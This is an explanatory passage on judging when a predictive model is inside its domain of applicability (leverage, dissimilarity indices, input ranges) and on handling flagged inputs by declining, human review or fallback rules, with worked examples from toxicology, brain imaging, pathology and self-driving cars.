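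A common test uses *leverage*, which measures how far a chemical's descriptors lie from the average of the training chemicals, allowing for how much the descriptors vary. For a linear model with a single descriptor x and n training chemicals, the leverage is

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the training average. A typical rule puts a chemical outside the domain if h exceeds 3p/n, where p is the number of coefficients in the model, including the constant. With several descriptors, leverage ranks chemicals in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance from a single mean.

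Suppose the ten training chemicals have descriptor values 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6. Their average is 3, the squared deviations from that average sum to 60, and the limit is 3 × 2/10 = 0.6.

| New chemical's value | Leverage | Distance to the nearest training value | Inside the domain by leverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 2 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.52 | 2 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.70 | 3 | No |

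The value 3 has the lowest possible leverage, although it lies in the middle of a gap. The value 8 also passes the leverage test, although it is outside the convex hull. Leverage is a sensible measure if the relationship is a straight line, because values on both sides of the gap then determine the line across it. If toxicity peaks at 3, the test gives no warning. A rule that accepted only chemicals within 1 unit of a training value would reject 3, 8 and 9.

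Environmental scientists use a distance rule to define an *area of applicability*. They fit a model to places where someone has measured, say, soil carbon, then predict it elsewhere from climate and satellite data. The method Meyer and Pebesma proposed in 2021 gives each new place a dissimilarity index, which is its distance to the nearest training site divided by the average distance between training sites. These are distances between predictor values, such as rainfall, not distances on the map, and more important predictors get more weight.

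If the nearest training site is 4 units away and the training sites are 10 units apart on average, the index is 0.4. The threshold comes from cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out some of the sites to test the model. Each held-out site is compared only with the sites used to train the model that predicted it, and the threshold is the highest resulting index, ignoring outliers. Holding out whole regions usually gives a higher threshold than holding out scattered sites, so the map covers more ground, but its error estimate also comes from the harder test.

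A simpler approach is to set a range for each input. *Predictive modeling of significance thresholding in activation likelihood estimation meta-analysis* describes models that replace a slow statistical calculation in brain-imaging research. They were accurate except on one real dataset, whose experiments reported many more points of brain activity than any in the simulated training data. The developers knew the exact training ranges, so they now restrict the models to datasets with 10 to 150 experiments and at most 300 subjects per experiment, among other limits. Separate ranges are easy to check, but they can allow combinations of values that never occurred in training.

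A stated domain is useful only if it describes the things that can go wrong. Uber's test cars could drive themselves only on roads the company had mapped, at up to 45 mph and not in heavy rain or snow. The Tempe crash happened within all these limits, which covered the roads and the weather but not what might be crossing in front of the car.

### What happens after a flag

Developers who deploy a detector must decide what the system should do when an input is flagged. It can decline to answer, hand the case to a person or fall back on a simpler rule. *PathoSafe*, which flags unusual cells in microscope images used to diagnose malaria, notes that turning these flags into a clinical action requires a rule for the whole slide, fixed in advance and tested on new slides. If a detector flags 5% of ordinary cells and a slide holds 1,000, an ordinary slide will have about 50 flags. Reviewing every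 slide with a flagged cell would therefore mean reviewing nearly all ordinary slides.

Declining to answer makes sense when the user can get the result another way. A brain-imaging researcher whose dataset is out of range can run the slow calculation. For a tumour sample, *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* suggests review by a specialist pathologist, another kind of molecular test or a discussion among experts. All of these take time, so a false alarm delays a diagnosis that the classifier would have got right.

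Having a person check a case is worthwhile when the probability of an error, multiplied by the harm it would cause, exceeds the burden of checking. Suppose that checking a liver outline takes 5 minutes and using a bad one wastes 2 hours. Checking then saves time on average if the chance of failure is above 5/120, or about 4%. In the study by Bennett and colleagues, 3.6% of the 500 outlines were failures, so checking every one would take slightly more time than it saved. Pairwise Surface DSC flagged about 86 outlines, and 21% of those were failures, so checking the flagged ones would save time. If a bad outline could injure a patient, the harm would be far greater and checking every outline might be justified.

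This calculation assumes that the person is available and paying attention. In Tempe, the operator was in the car but had stopped watching the road, which the NTSB describes as a typical effect of relying on automation. In San Francisco, there were too few people to handle the requests.

Fallback rules avoid the wait, but they have to be safe in the situation that triggered them. Stopping, the usual fallback for a self-driving car, may be safe for one car on a quiet street but not for hundreds at busy junctions during an emergency. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others during the power cut, so clearing the streets could depend on the order in which the cars moved.

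Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, and vehicles at dark signals then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", its product director said (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This should prevent the same backlog, but it removes a human check at some junctions. It also depends on someone recognising the event and sending the message, which may not happen in time if the next unusual situation is different.
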